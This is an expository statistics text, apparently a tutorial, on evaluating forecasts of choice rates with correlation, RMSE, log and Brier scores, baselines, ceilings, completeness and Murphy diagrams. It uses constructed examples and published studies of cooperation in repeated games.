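1. Subtract the mean from each series. The observed rates have a mean of 0.6625, which leaves 0.2875, 0.0375, −0.0625 and −0.2625. Model D's forecasts have a mean of 0.6475, which leaves 0.3525, 0.0525, −0.1575 and −0.2475.
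2. Multiply the two deviations in each period and add up the products, which gives 0.1781.
3. Square the deviations and add them up within each series, which gives 0.1569 for the observed rates and 0.2131 for the forecasts.
4. Divide 0.1781 by √(0.1569 × 0.2131), or 0.1828. The result is 0.974.

The correlation is 1.000 for Model A, 0.966 for Model B and 0.765 for Model C. Model A scores highest even though it is 30 percentage points too low in every period, because step 1 removes any constant error. Step 4 also removes differences in scale. A model that forecast 0.5095, 0.5070, 0.5060 and 0.5040 would also have a correlation of 1, despite predicting almost no decline.

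### Splitting squared error into three parts

The errors that correlation ignores still count towards RMSE on averages, and a little algebra separates them. Let $s_m$ and $s_o$ be the standard deviations of the predicted and observed rates, calculated by dividing by G. Each error is the difference between two deviations plus the difference between the means:

$$m_g-o_g=\big[(m_g-\bar m)-(o_g-\bar o)\big]+(\bar m-\bar o).$$

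Now square both sides and average over the groups. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average of the squared bracket is $s_m^2+s_o^2-2r s_m s_o$, which equals $(s_m-s_o)^2+2s_m s_o(1-r)$. Hence

$$\text{MSE}=(\bar m-\bar o)^2+(s_m-s_o)^2+2s_m s_o(1-r).$$

The link between squared error and correlation goes back to *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error* (Murphy, 1988), which also measured the size of the terms in real forecasts of rain probability and minimum temperature. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves the formula in the form given here. "Murphy's decomposition" can also mean the split into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, as in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026).

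| Part of the squared error | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.0900 | 0.0053 | 0.0068 | 0.0002 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0 | 0.0038 | 0.0512 | 0.0011 |
| Imperfect correlation | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0395 | 0.0024 |
| Total | 0.0900 | 0.0109 | 0.0975 | 0.0037 |

All of Model A's error comes from the difference in means, 0.3625 against 0.6625. For Model D, the means differ by only 0.015, and the standard deviation is 0.231 for the forecasts and 0.198 for the observed rates. Most of its small error is in the third part, 2 × 0.231 × 0.198 × (1 − 0.974) = 0.0024. Model B has a smaller third part than Model D despite its lower correlation, because the formula multiplies 1 − r by the standard deviation of the forecasts, and Model B's forecasts vary less.

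A researcher can correct the first two parts by shifting and stretching the forecasts. The best straight-line correction leaves a mean squared error of $s_o^2(1-r^2)$. It would reduce Model A's RMSE on averages from 0.300 to zero, but Model C's only from 0.312 to 0.127. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) studied a version of correlation that weather forecasters use for departures from the normal climate, and concluded that its square measures potential rather than actual skill. A researcher can achieve that potential skill only by estimating the correction on separate data.

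The same formula shows how much Nay and Vorobeychik's models could gain from such a correction. The cooperation rates in their thirty games have a standard deviation of about 0.193, so the lowest RMSE that a straight-line correction could achieve is roughly:

| Model | Correlation, by game | Published RMSE | Lowest RMSE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-only | 0.819 | 0.113 | 0.111 |
| Full | 0.774 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
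| Dynamic-only | 0.721 | 0.136 | 0.134 |
| fEWA | 0.106 | 0.194 | 0.192 |

None of the four models would improve much, because their predictions have the right average and vary about as much as they should given how well the models distinguish the games. Correlation and RMSE therefore rank the models in the same order.

### Correlation within one game and pooled over many

With several series, a researcher can calculate r within each one or pool all the points and calculate a single r. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a model predicts three periods in each of two games:

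| | Observed rates | Predicted rates | r within the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | −1 |
| Game 2 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | −1 |

The model predicts that cooperation will rise in both games, but it falls in both. Over all six points, r is still 0.81, because the model correctly predicts that people cooperate more in the first game than in the second, and this difference dominates the calculation.

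Nay and Vorobeychik pooled 212 points, one for each period of each game, and obtained correlations of 0.755 for the full model and 0.709 for the static-only model. They present these as results on the dynamics of cooperation, but the static-only model is defined to use only the rules of the game, which do not change from one period to the next. We can infer from this definition that its forecast should be a flat line in every game, apart from simulation noise, and that its whole correlation should come from differences between games. The paper's appendix plots the model's forecasts for every game, so a reader can check whether the lines are flat.

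If the forecasts are flat within each game, the correlation of 0.709 also puts a lower bound on how much the games differ. Such forecasts can't have a higher pooled correlation than forecasting each game's average observed rate would, so differences between games must account for at least 0.709², or half, of the variance in the 212 observed rates.

The full model's pooled correlation is only 0.046 higher, so most of it could come from the same source. The full model probably captures some change within games, since it beats the static-only model on the pooled points despite having a lower correlation across the games' averages. But we can't tell how much from the 0.755, or from the p-value below 0.001 that Nay and Vorobeychik report for it. That p-value is only for a test of whether the correlation is zero, and a standard test would give the static-only model a p-value below 0.001 too.

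Subtracting each game's mean from its predicted and observed rates before pooling them measures the match within games. In the two-game example, this changes r from 0.81 to −1. Anyone can calculate the observed rates for the real games from *NV_games*, a public data set for the programming language R that contains all the choices, but getting the models' forecasts would require refitting the models. The data set's documentation describes the variable delta as the probability that the game ends after each round, whereas the original paper defines it as the probability that the game continues.

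Pooling over very different games also makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose the observed rate is always the forecast plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then r is 0.89 if the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.20, but 0.45 if it is 0.05, although the RMSE is 0.10 in both cases. Correlations from studies with different ranges of conditions are therefore not comparable.

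Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Thorpe and colleagues report in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* that correlation scores at several weather centres were higher than normal when pressure was unusually high in the Arctic and low in mid-latitudes. Some people complain that the score rewards large departures from normal weather as much as better forecasting.

### Why the constant baseline had a correlation of −0.697

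Nay and Vorobeychik's baseline, which forecasts the average level of cooperation, has a correlation of −0.697 over the 212 points and −0.724 over the thirty games. These negative values probably come from the cross-validation rather than from a systematic tendency to predict the opposite of what people did. A forecast that never varies has no defined correlation, so the baseline must have varied from game to game, probably because the cross-validation computes the average for each test game from the other twenty-nine.

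Leaving out a game with a high rate lowers the average of the rest. If every game counts equally, the baseline forecast for game g is

$$b_g=\frac{G\bar o-o_g}{G-1}=\bar o-\frac{o_g-\bar o}{G-1}.$$

This is a decreasing linear function of $o_g$, so r is exactly −1 whatever the data. In the constructed example, leaving out one period at a time gives baseline forecasts of 0.567, 0.650, 0.683 and 0.750, which rise as the observed rates fall from 0.95 to 0.40.

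With thirty games, the forecast varies very little. It would be 0.419 for the game where players cooperated 10 per cent of the time and 0.396 for the one where they cooperated 78 per cent of the time. Each error is 30/29 times the error from forecasting the overall average, so the RMSE should be about 0.200, close to the published 0.203. The size of the variation doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on its direction.

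The published correlations are weaker than −1 probably because the games did not count equally. If the baseline is the average over all choices in the training games, leaving out a game with many choices changes it more than leaving out a game with few, so the forecasts no longer lie on a single line. Over the 212 points, the forecast also stays constant within each game while the observed rate changes. Neither negative correlation shows that the baseline is much worse than fEWA. The pooled correlations are −0.697 for the baseline and 0.241 for fEWA, but their RMSEs by period are close, at 0.224 and 0.213.

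Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that the same problem affects ordinary models. They generated random yes-or-no outcomes, for which the area under the ROC curve should be 0.5. The training average is slightly lower when the left-out outcome is 1, so a rule that returned the negative of that average scored a perfect 1. Logistic regression scored only 0.23 on average, because models with little to learn from tend to forecast something close to the training average. The effect was strongest in models with heavy *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps parameters small, so a researcher who uses leave-one-out scores to set the penalty may make it too weak.

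Their remedy is to remove one more case from the training data, one whose outcome is the opposite of the test case's, so that the training average is the same every time. Logistic regression then scored about 0.5 on the random data. Across 49 public data sets, its median area under the curve rose from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains were smaller in four published medical analyses, between 0.005 and 0.021.

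Rates are harder to balance than yes-or-no outcomes because there may be no case that exactly offsets the missing one. For numerical outcomes, Austin and colleagues also remove the case that brings the training average closest to the overall average without crossing it, or no case if none would help. For the four periods, this changes the baseline forecasts to 0.650, 0.650, 0.675 and 0.750, but r rises only from −1 to −0.86. This rule can't produce a positive correlation for a baseline that forecasts the training average, because that average never crosses the overall average.

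The remedy is therefore more useful for models than for the baseline, whose correlation is best left out of the comparison. Austin and colleagues also considered adjusting the predictions for the training average afterwards instead of changing the training data, but they advise against this because it made some models look better than they were.

### Short series, flat forecasts and shared trends

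Any two points lie on a straight line, so with two periods r is always 1 or −1, unless one of the series is flat. Two of Nay and Vorobeychik's games lasted only two periods, so a within-game correlation for either would show only whether the model predicted the direction of change correctly.

Correlations over three or four periods are not much more informative. If predicted and observed rates are unrelated, normally distributed and independent across periods, r will be above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 per cent of the time with three periods. With four periods, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so a correlation at least as high as Model C's 0.765 would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

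The correlation r is undefined if either series is flat, because a flat series has a standard deviation of zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Software usually returns a missing value. Averaging the correlations over games and dropping the missing ones therefore leaves out every game where the model predicted no change, including those where it was right. It is safer to report how many values are missing and to use RMSE for those games.

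Correlation can be computed for an almost flat series, but it may reflect only noise. If 100 different people choose in each period and the true rate stays at 0.5, the observed rate still varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that correctly predicts a nearly constant rate can have any correlation, depending on how its small movements happen to line up with this noise.

A shared trend causes the opposite problem, a high correlation that takes little skill to achieve. When cooperation declines steadily, almost any model that predicts a steady decline will correlate highly with the observed rates. In the constructed example, a forecast that falls by the same amount every period has a correlation of 0.988, higher than those of Models B, C and D. The correlation is the same whether the forecast falls by 10 percentage points a period or by one.

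Two unrelated series can also share a trend. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule discussed the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation was about 0.95. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated *random walks*, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The usual significance test indicated a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs.

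A model of cooperation, unlike Yule's marriages, is supposed to predict the decline, among other things. But predicting the direction of a trend is a weak test. Correlating the changes from each period to the next is a stronger one. In the constructed example, this lowers Model B's correlation from 0.966 to 0.17 and Model D's from 0.974 to 0.25. Three changes are too few to rank the models, but most of the original correlation clearly came from the shared decline. Changes are also noisier than rates, so this test needs many people in each period.

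Nay and Vorobeychik highlight one game in which the full model predicted the initial level of cooperation almost exactly, and its predictions for the next seven periods correlated perfectly with the observed rates. The initial prediction is more impressive because the model had no data from that game. The perfect correlation adds less, because a predicted decline half as steep as the real one would also have produced it, and because this game was picked from thirty.

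### When to use correlation, and how to repair it

Correlation is the right score when the level and scale of the predictions do not matter. A theory may predict that one set of rules will produce more cooperation than another without giving a rate for either. Its predictions may also be an index with no natural units, such as the payoff indices that Nay and Vorobeychik use as predictors, which correlation can score but RMSE can't. If only the order matters, Spearman's rank correlation is better because it compares ranks and so doesn't require a straight-line relationship.

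Someone comparing experimental designs to find the rules with the most cooperation may also need only to rank the designs. The static-only model's correlation of 0.819 across games is useful evidence for this purpose, but it is not enough to show whether cooperation would exceed 50 per cent.

Nay and Vorobeychik also use correlation to check their model's predictions of *inertia*, the probability that a player who cooperated last time cooperates again. Predicted and actual inertia have a correlation of 0.74 across the thirty games, so the model is fairly good at identifying the games where players are most likely to keep cooperating. But it could overstate inertia by 20 percentage points in every game and have the same correlation. Errors in inertia accumulate over a run, so the average predicted and actual values would be worth reporting too.

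When the level matters, the simplest fix is to report the information that r leaves out alongside it. A standard for checking long-range weather forecasts, published by the Met Office, calls for the correlation, variance and bias terms of the squared error as well as the total. For choice rates, the difference in means and the slope of a regression of observed on predicted rates serve the same purpose. A slope of 1 means that the forecasts vary by the right amount, a slope below 1 that they vary too much, and a slope above 1 that they vary too little. The slope is 1.00 for Model A, 1.40 for Model B, 0.36 for Model C and 0.84 for Model D. In climpred, a software package for scoring climate forecasts, errors in the mean are called unconditional bias and errors in the slope are called conditional bias.

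The *concordance correlation coefficient*, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, combines everything in one number:

$$r_c=\frac{2r s_m s_o}{s_m^2+s_o^2+(\bar m-\bar o)^2}.$$

It equals 1 only if every predicted rate matches the observed one. Model D now comes first with 0.961, followed by Model B with 0.828, Model C with 0.569 and Model A with 0.466.

Concordance is a better summary than r for predicted rates, but it does not replace RMSE. Model C ranks above Model A on concordance even though its RMSE is slightly higher, at 0.312 against 0.300. Concordance equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the denominator above, which grows with the variance of the model's forecasts. Model C's forecasts jump between 0.99 and 0.01, so its denominator is larger and the same error lowers its concordance less. Like r, concordance also depends on how much the observed rates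 vary, so it is no easier than r to compare across studies.

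## Comparing a score with a baseline and a ceiling

A score depends on how predictable the choices are as well as on how good the model is, so the score alone doesn't show how good the model is. In *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) therefore measure how much of the predictable variation in the data a model captures.

In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a yes-or-no outcome depends on two yes-or-no features, whose four combinations are equally common. The true probabilities for the four combinations are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in one data set, and 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 in another. A model that forecasts 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 has a Brier score of 0.125 on both. No model using the same two features could do better on the first data set, but a better model would score 0.045 on the second.

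To tell such cases apart, an evaluator needs a *baseline* and a *ceiling*. The baseline is a simple forecast that a model should beat. The ceiling is the expected score of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. For errors such as RMSE, lower is better, so this score is a floor.

### Three baselines

The easiest baseline is a coin flip, a forecast of 0.5 for every choice. If ties count as half correct, its accuracy is 0.5. Its log score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693, and its RMSE on single choices is 0.5 because every error is 0.5. These values are the same for any data set.

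The average choice rate is usually a harder baseline to beat. If a share ō of people take option 1 and the forecast is always ō, the accuracy is the larger of ō and 1 − ō, the log score is minus the entropy of ō, and the Brier score is ō(1 − ō). When 95 per cent of people take the same option, this baseline has an accuracy of 0.95, so a model with an accuracy of 0.94 is less accurate than a forecast that ignores the circumstances.

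An average taken from other conditions can predict worse than a coin flip. Nay and Vorobeychik used such a baseline, and its log scores were −0.700 in the first period and −0.695 in later periods, both slightly worse than a coin flip's −0.693. Their fEWA model scored −0.688 and −0.687, only slightly better than a coin flip.

The third baseline predicts that the person will repeat their last choice, like the repetition model for the reversal task. To avoid forecasts of 0 and 1, the evaluator can estimate from training data how often people repeat a choice, and give the last choice that probability, r. If r is above 0.5, the expected accuracy is r, the expected log score is minus the entropy of r, and the expected Brier score is r(1 − r). A person's first choice has no earlier choice to repeat, so the baseline uses the average rate for it. This baseline works only for next-choice forecasts.

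This baseline matters most when behaviour is habitual, because a model can then score well just by copying the last choice. If we compared the model with the average rate instead, we would give it full credit for that copying.

In slides for a 2022 talk on repeated games, for example, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report that predicting a repeat of the player's previous action was right 87.3 per cent of the time. The simplest model they fitted was right 81.4 per cent of the time, and the best 93.8 per cent. On the log score, however, even the simplest fitted model beat repetition, at −0.343 against −0.383.

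Nay and Vorobeychik do not report this baseline, although a player's own previous action was the strongest predictor in their model. They compare the full model's 86 per cent accuracy in later periods with 62 per cent for the average rate. If their players repeated themselves about as often as those in the other data, repetition could account for most or all of the 24-point gap. The log score is more likely to show whether the model improves on repetition, which would match the model's −0.359 per choice only if players repeated about 88 per cent of their moves. The choices are public, so anyone can check how often players repeated a move.

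### The ceiling for each score

Suppose choice i has a true probability $q_i$ of going to option 1. Accuracy, the log score and the Brier score are all proper, so the ceiling is what the honest forecast, $p_i=q_i$, can expect. That is the larger of $q_i$ and $1-q_i$ for accuracy, minus the entropy $H(q_i)$ for the log score, and $q_i(1-q_i)$ for the Brier score. Averaging over n choices gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_i\max(q_i,1-q_i),\qquad \text{log score}=-\frac1n\sum_i H(q_i),$$

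$$\text{RMSE on single choices}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}.$$

If every choice has a true probability of 0.7, the ceiling is 0.70 for accuracy and −0.611 for the log score, and the floor for RMSE is 0.458. These are expected values, so a model can do slightly better on a particular sample by luck.

Sampling noise in the observed rates limits how good scores on averages can be, too. If the observed rates in the constructed example were the true probabilities, a forecaster who knew them would still, in a new sample of the same size, have an RMSE on averages of about √(0.1844/100) = 0.043 and a correlation of about 0.98.

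The true probability, and with it the ceiling, depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder published enough counts to work this out for 167,468 choices in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, all made after the first round. They split the choices by what had happened in the round before:

| Player's last move | Partner's last move | Choices | Share who now cooperate |
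|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 59,436 | 96.6% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 16,704 | 30.6% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 16,704 | 33.2% |
| Defect | Defect | 74,624 | 5.2% |

The groups are so large that we can treat these shares as true probabilities for someone who knows only the last round. The baselines and the ceiling follow from them:

| Forecast | Accuracy | Log score | RMSE on single choices |
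|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| Average rate | 57% | −0.683 | 0.495 |
| Repeat the last choice | 86% | −0.401 | 0.344 |
| Ceiling, given the last round | 90% | −0.269 | 0.277 |

Predicting that players will repeat their last move is usually wrong in only one of the four situations, when the player cooperated and the partner defected. Most players then switch to defection, which accounts for the whole gap of four percentage points in accuracy. The gap in the log score is larger because a forecaster who knows the partner's move can also be more confident after a round in which both players made the same move.

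The best model in the slides had an accuracy of 93.8 per cent, which is above this ceiling. This is possible because the model was scored on choices from the last third of the games, which may be easier to predict, and because a model that uses more than the last round has a higher ceiling.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeated choices

With real data, the evaluator has to estimate the true probabilities from choices that people made under identical conditions, where "identical" means that everything the forecaster may see is the same. Fudenberg and colleagues use a *lookup table*:

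1. Give each distinct set of conditions its own row.
2. In the training data, find the share of people who took option 1 in each row.
3. Use these shares as forecasts for the held-out choices, and score them.
4. Repeat over the folds of a cross-validation and average the results.

With enough choices in every row, no other forecast based on the same conditions can do much better.

One application was to predict how people imitate coin flips. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the data in detail. Participants made up strings of eight heads or tails that were meant to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth from the first seven. There are 128 possible sequences of seven, and the 21,975 strings supplied about 170 examples of each on average. Predicting 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. A model in which people avoid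 long runs of the same side lowered this to 0.2492, and even the lookup table lowered it only to 0.2441.

In the same data, the floor depends on which information the predictions use. A table based only on flips four to seven scored 0.2478, and one based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips scored 0.2464. A model based on the number of heads could therefore predict as well as its inputs allow and still miss much of what is predictable from the full sequence.

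Lookup tables give poor estimates of the ceiling when conditions rarely repeat. After ten rounds, a two-player game has more than a million possible histories, and most will never occur twice. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest using a flexible machine-learning model instead. The true ceiling is at least as high as that model's held-out score but may be higher, so using the score as the ceiling can make other models look more complete than they are.

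A stand-in for the ceiling can predict less accurately than the model under test. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder had too little data to estimate the ceiling for average cooperation in a session. Their learning model had a mean squared error of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the best machine-learning method and 0.0517 for a constant forecast. Using the machine-learning method as the ceiling would make the learning model 101 per cent complete.

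### The share of possible improvement

With a baseline and a ceiling, the evaluator can state how much of the distance between them a model covers:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{model's score}-\text{baseline's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{baseline's score}}.$$

The share is 0 for a model that equals the baseline, 1 for one that reaches the ceiling, and negative for one that is worse than the baseline. The formula works whether higher or lower scores are better, because reversing the sign of the scores changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

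Weather forecasters call this kind of ratio a *skill score*. Gneiting and Raftery explain that its ceiling is usually perfect foresight, a forecast that assigns probability 1 to whatever happens. For example, the Brier skill score in Baggio and Muzy (2026), *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the Brier score of always forecasting the average rate. Completeness, proposed by Fudenberg and colleagues, has the same form, but its ceiling is the best score achievable from the available information.

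For Model B in the constructed example, take the observed rates of 0.95, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 as the true probabilities and the overall rate of 0.6625 as the baseline forecast:

| Score | Baseline | Model B | Ceiling or floor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6625 | 0.6625 | 0.7125 | 0% |
| Log score | −0.639 | −0.573 | −0.539 | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.2236 | 0.1953 | 0.1844 | 72% |

Model B's skill would be only 10 per cent on the log score and 13 per cent on the Brier score if the ceiling were perfect foresight. Most of its remaining error is variation among people in the same period.

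Model B's 0 per cent share on accuracy is sensitive to small changes in its forecasts, because the baseline and the ceiling differ by only 20 correct calls out of 400. Moving its third forecast from 0.49 to 0.51 would raise the share to 100 per cent. When the baseline is close to the ceiling, reporting the scores of the model, the baseline and the ceiling is better than reporting the share alone.

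The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of ceiling. In the Prisoner's Dilemma data above, predicting that each player will repeat their last choice achieves 88 per cent of the possible improvement over the average rate on accuracy, and 68 per cent on the log score. A model that achieves 88 per cent on accuracy may therefore be no more accurate than this simple rule.

A high share also does not show that a theory's assumptions are right. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a model flexible enough to produce any pattern would be fully complete and make no testable prediction. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) addresses this by drawing a theory's parameters from the values that earlier studies support instead of fitting them to the data set. On the prices that people put on lotteries, cumulative prospect theory, in which people misweigh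 probabilities, kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted. A rival theory based on aversion to disappointment kept only 3 per cent, so most of its success had come from the fitting.

### Noisy ceilings

A lookup table with few choices per row misestimates the ceiling, and the direction of the error depends on which choices the evaluator scores. If the table is scored on the choices it was built from, it looks too good, because the expected Brier score for a row of n independent choices is too low by a fraction 1/n. Model B's floor of 0.1844 has this bias because it comes from the observed rates. With 100 people per period, the correction raises the floor to about 0.186 and Model B's share from 72 to 76 per cent.

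A table's score on held-out choices understates how well those choices can be predicted, because the table's rates contain sampling error. Fudenberg and colleagues recalculated the floor for the coin-flip strings with only a tenth of the data and got 0.2592, which is worse than a coin flip. If that were the true floor, no model could beat the baseline.

They conclude that the full data set is large enough, since using 70 per cent of it gives almost the same floor, 0.2448 instead of 0.2441. But that difference of 0.0007 is nearly as large as the model's improvement over the baseline, 0.0008. For probabilities near one half, sampling error raises a table's expected Brier score by a fraction of roughly the number of rows divided by the number of training choices. For the full data, that is 128/19,800, or 0.6 per cent. Removing this error would put the floor near 0.2425 and lower the model's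 completeness from 14 per cent to about 11 per cent. The same formula predicts a score of 0.2504 with a fifth of the data, which is the score they found. Their main conclusion still holds, because the model misses most of the predictable pattern with either floor.

### Baselines that use the test data

A baseline that predicts the average rate in the test data has an unfair advantage, because that rate is calculated from the outcomes being predicted. If n independent choices share a true probability q, the expected Brier score of this baseline is q(1 − q)(1 − 1/n). For ten choices with a true probability of 0.5, that is 0.225. A forecaster who knew the true probability would have an expected score of 0.25, which is worse, and so would appear to have negative skill.

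*Figuring Out Figure 1* (Simmons, 2026) traces a published result to this problem. The original study used ten-fold cross-validation on small psychology experiments and measured skill against the mean of each test fold. In one fold of 11 people, nearly everyone gave a rating close to the top of a nine-point scale, so the fold's mean was almost impossible to beat. The model's skill there was −8.1, although its parameters were almost the same as in a fold where its skill was slightly positive. With three larger folds instead of ten, average skill for the whole sample rose from −0.88 to 0.03.

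Calculating the average from training data fixes this, and is all a real forecaster could do. With leave-one-out cross-validation, though, that average moves in the opposite direction to the rate being predicted. Simmons also recommends pooling the errors from all folds before computing the ratio, so that one unusual fold can't dominate. Pooling alone changes the worst sample's skill from −0.88 to −0.15.

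### Why a skill score may reward dishonest forecasts

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose an evaluator computes Brier skill for each choice separately, against a baseline that gives option 1 a probability of 0.30, and averages the results. The baseline's squared error is 0.49 if the person takes option 1 and 0.09 if the person takes option 2. Brier skill divides the model's squared error by the baseline's, so the model's squared errors count more than five times as much when the person takes option 2. If the true probability of option 1 is 0.50, a forecast of about 0.16 has the highest expected skill.

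The incentive fades if the evaluator sums the errors over many choices before dividing, because the baseline's average error then hardly depends on any single outcome. It disappears with a coin-flip baseline, whose squared error is always 0.25. The ratio can't change the ranking of models scored on the same choices with the same baseline and ceiling, since it only shifts and rescales their scores. The risk comes from tuning a model to maximise the ratio, or from averaging the ratio over many small groups. A modeller can avoid both by choosing the model on its log score or Brier score and calculating the ratio afterwards.

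## What it means when the scores disagree

Two scores disagree when they rank the same models differently. In the constructed example, Model A wins on correlation, B on the log score, C on accuracy and D on RMSE:

| | Accuracy | Log score | RMSE on averages | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5625 | −0.776 | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| Model B | 0.6625 | −0.573 | 0.104 | 0.966 |
| Model C | 0.7125 | −1.331 | 0.312 | 0.765 |
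| Model D | 0.6625 | −∞ | 0.060 | 0.974 |

Three of the winners have a serious fault that has little or no effect on their best score. Model A's predictions are 30 percentage points too low in every period, but correlation is unaffected by constant errors. Model C's predictions are far too confident, but accuracy does not depend on confidence. Model D gave zero probability to a choice that five people made, but squared error barely penalises this.

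Model B's fault is milder. Its forecasts range only from 0.45 to 0.80, while the observed rates range from 0.40 to 0.95. This narrower range doesn't lower the correlation, which is unaffected by scale. The log score penalises it, but less than it penalises the faults of the other three models.

### One formula for three scores

Accuracy, the Brier score and the log score can all be computed for a single choice, and on one yes-or-no choice they never rank two forecasts in opposite orders. The forecast that gives the chosen option a higher probability has the better Brier score and log score, and its accuracy is at least as good. With three or more options, however, a forecast that favors the wrong option can have a better Brier score than one that favors the right option, as *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) explains.

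The disagreements come from adding up many choices. In the first period of the example, Model D's forecast of 1.00 is better than Model B's 0.80 for the 95 people who took option 1 and worse for the other five. In squared error, Model D gains 95 × 0.04 = 3.8 points and loses 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, so its total is better than Model B's. In log-likelihood, it gains 21.2 points but loses infinitely many, so its total is worse.

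A single formula covers all three scores. It builds on the rule for unequal costs: if wrongly calling option 1 costs c and wrongly calling option 2 costs 1 − c, call option 1 when p is above c. This cut is the *threshold* for the decision. The cost of acting on the forecast is

$$L_c(p,y)=\begin{cases} c & \text{if } p>c \text{ and } y=0,\\ 1-c & \text{if } p\le c \text{ and } y=1,\\ 0 & \text{if the call is right.}\end{cases}$$

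Each score adds up this cost over all thresholds, using a weight w(c):

$$\text{score}=\int_0^1 L_c(p,y)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

| Score (lower is better) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong calls, or 1 − accuracy | 2 at c = 0.5, nothing elsewhere |
| Brier score | 2 at every threshold |
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) |

Model B's first forecast, 0.80, can serve as a check. If the person takes option 1, the forecast leads to a wrong call only at thresholds of 0.80 and above, where the cost is 1 − c. The two integrals are

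$$\int_{0.8}^{1}2(1-c)\,dc=0.04=(1-0.8)^2,\qquad \int_{0.8}^{1}\frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln 0.8=0.223.$$

If the person takes option 2, the wrong calls occur at thresholds below 0.80, where the cost is c:

$$\int_{0}^{0.8}2c\,dc=0.64=0.8^2,\qquad \int_{0}^{0.8}\frac{c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln 0.2=1.609.$$

These are the Brier score and log loss of the forecast. Accuracy uses only the threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the forecast counts as a prediction of option 1, and its loss is 0 if the prediction is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. Doubling the loss gives 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

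The formula originated in educational testing. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted to score students on how probable they think each answer is, so that students expect their best score when they report what they really believe. For questions with two answers, they found a method that generates a practically unlimited number of such scores. Schervish (1989) generalised the result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*. Flores and colleagues credit him with recognising that the integral runs over decisions in which errors have different consequences, and they build on this to argue that researchers should choose a score by the decisions the forecasts will serve.

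Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome has a weight of this kind, and every nonnegative weight produces a proper score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds that the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every threshold. Accuracy has all its weight at 0.5, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

### Which thresholds decide the ranking

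The weights explain the winners in the constructed example. This table gives each model's cost per 100 choices at five thresholds:

| Threshold c | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.50 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| 0.75 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 17.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 18.6 | 2.1 |

Model C gives the lowest loss of the four models only when the threshold for predicting option 1 is between 0.49 and 0.60. Accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5, which is in that range. At a threshold of 0.98, where wrongly predicting option 1 is 49 times as bad as wrongly predicting option 2, acting on Model C's forecasts leads to 14 times as much loss as acting on Model B's.

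Model D does at least as well as Model B at every threshold up to 0.95 and worse at every threshold above it. Thresholds above 0.95 carry only 5 per cent of the Brier score's weight, so Model D has the better Brier score. In the log loss, the weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 51 at 0.98, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. Log loss gives equal total weight to cost ratios from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and from 100 to 1,000.

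Model B's loss is never higher than Model A's at any threshold, so no proper score can rank A above B, however it weights the thresholds. Correlation can, because it isn't a weighted average of these losses. A plot of loss against threshold, which forecasters call a *Murphy diagram*, is worth drawing before debating which score to use. If one model's curve is never above the other's, switching between proper scores can't reverse the ranking. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the score, and the crossing point separates the thresholds where each model does better.

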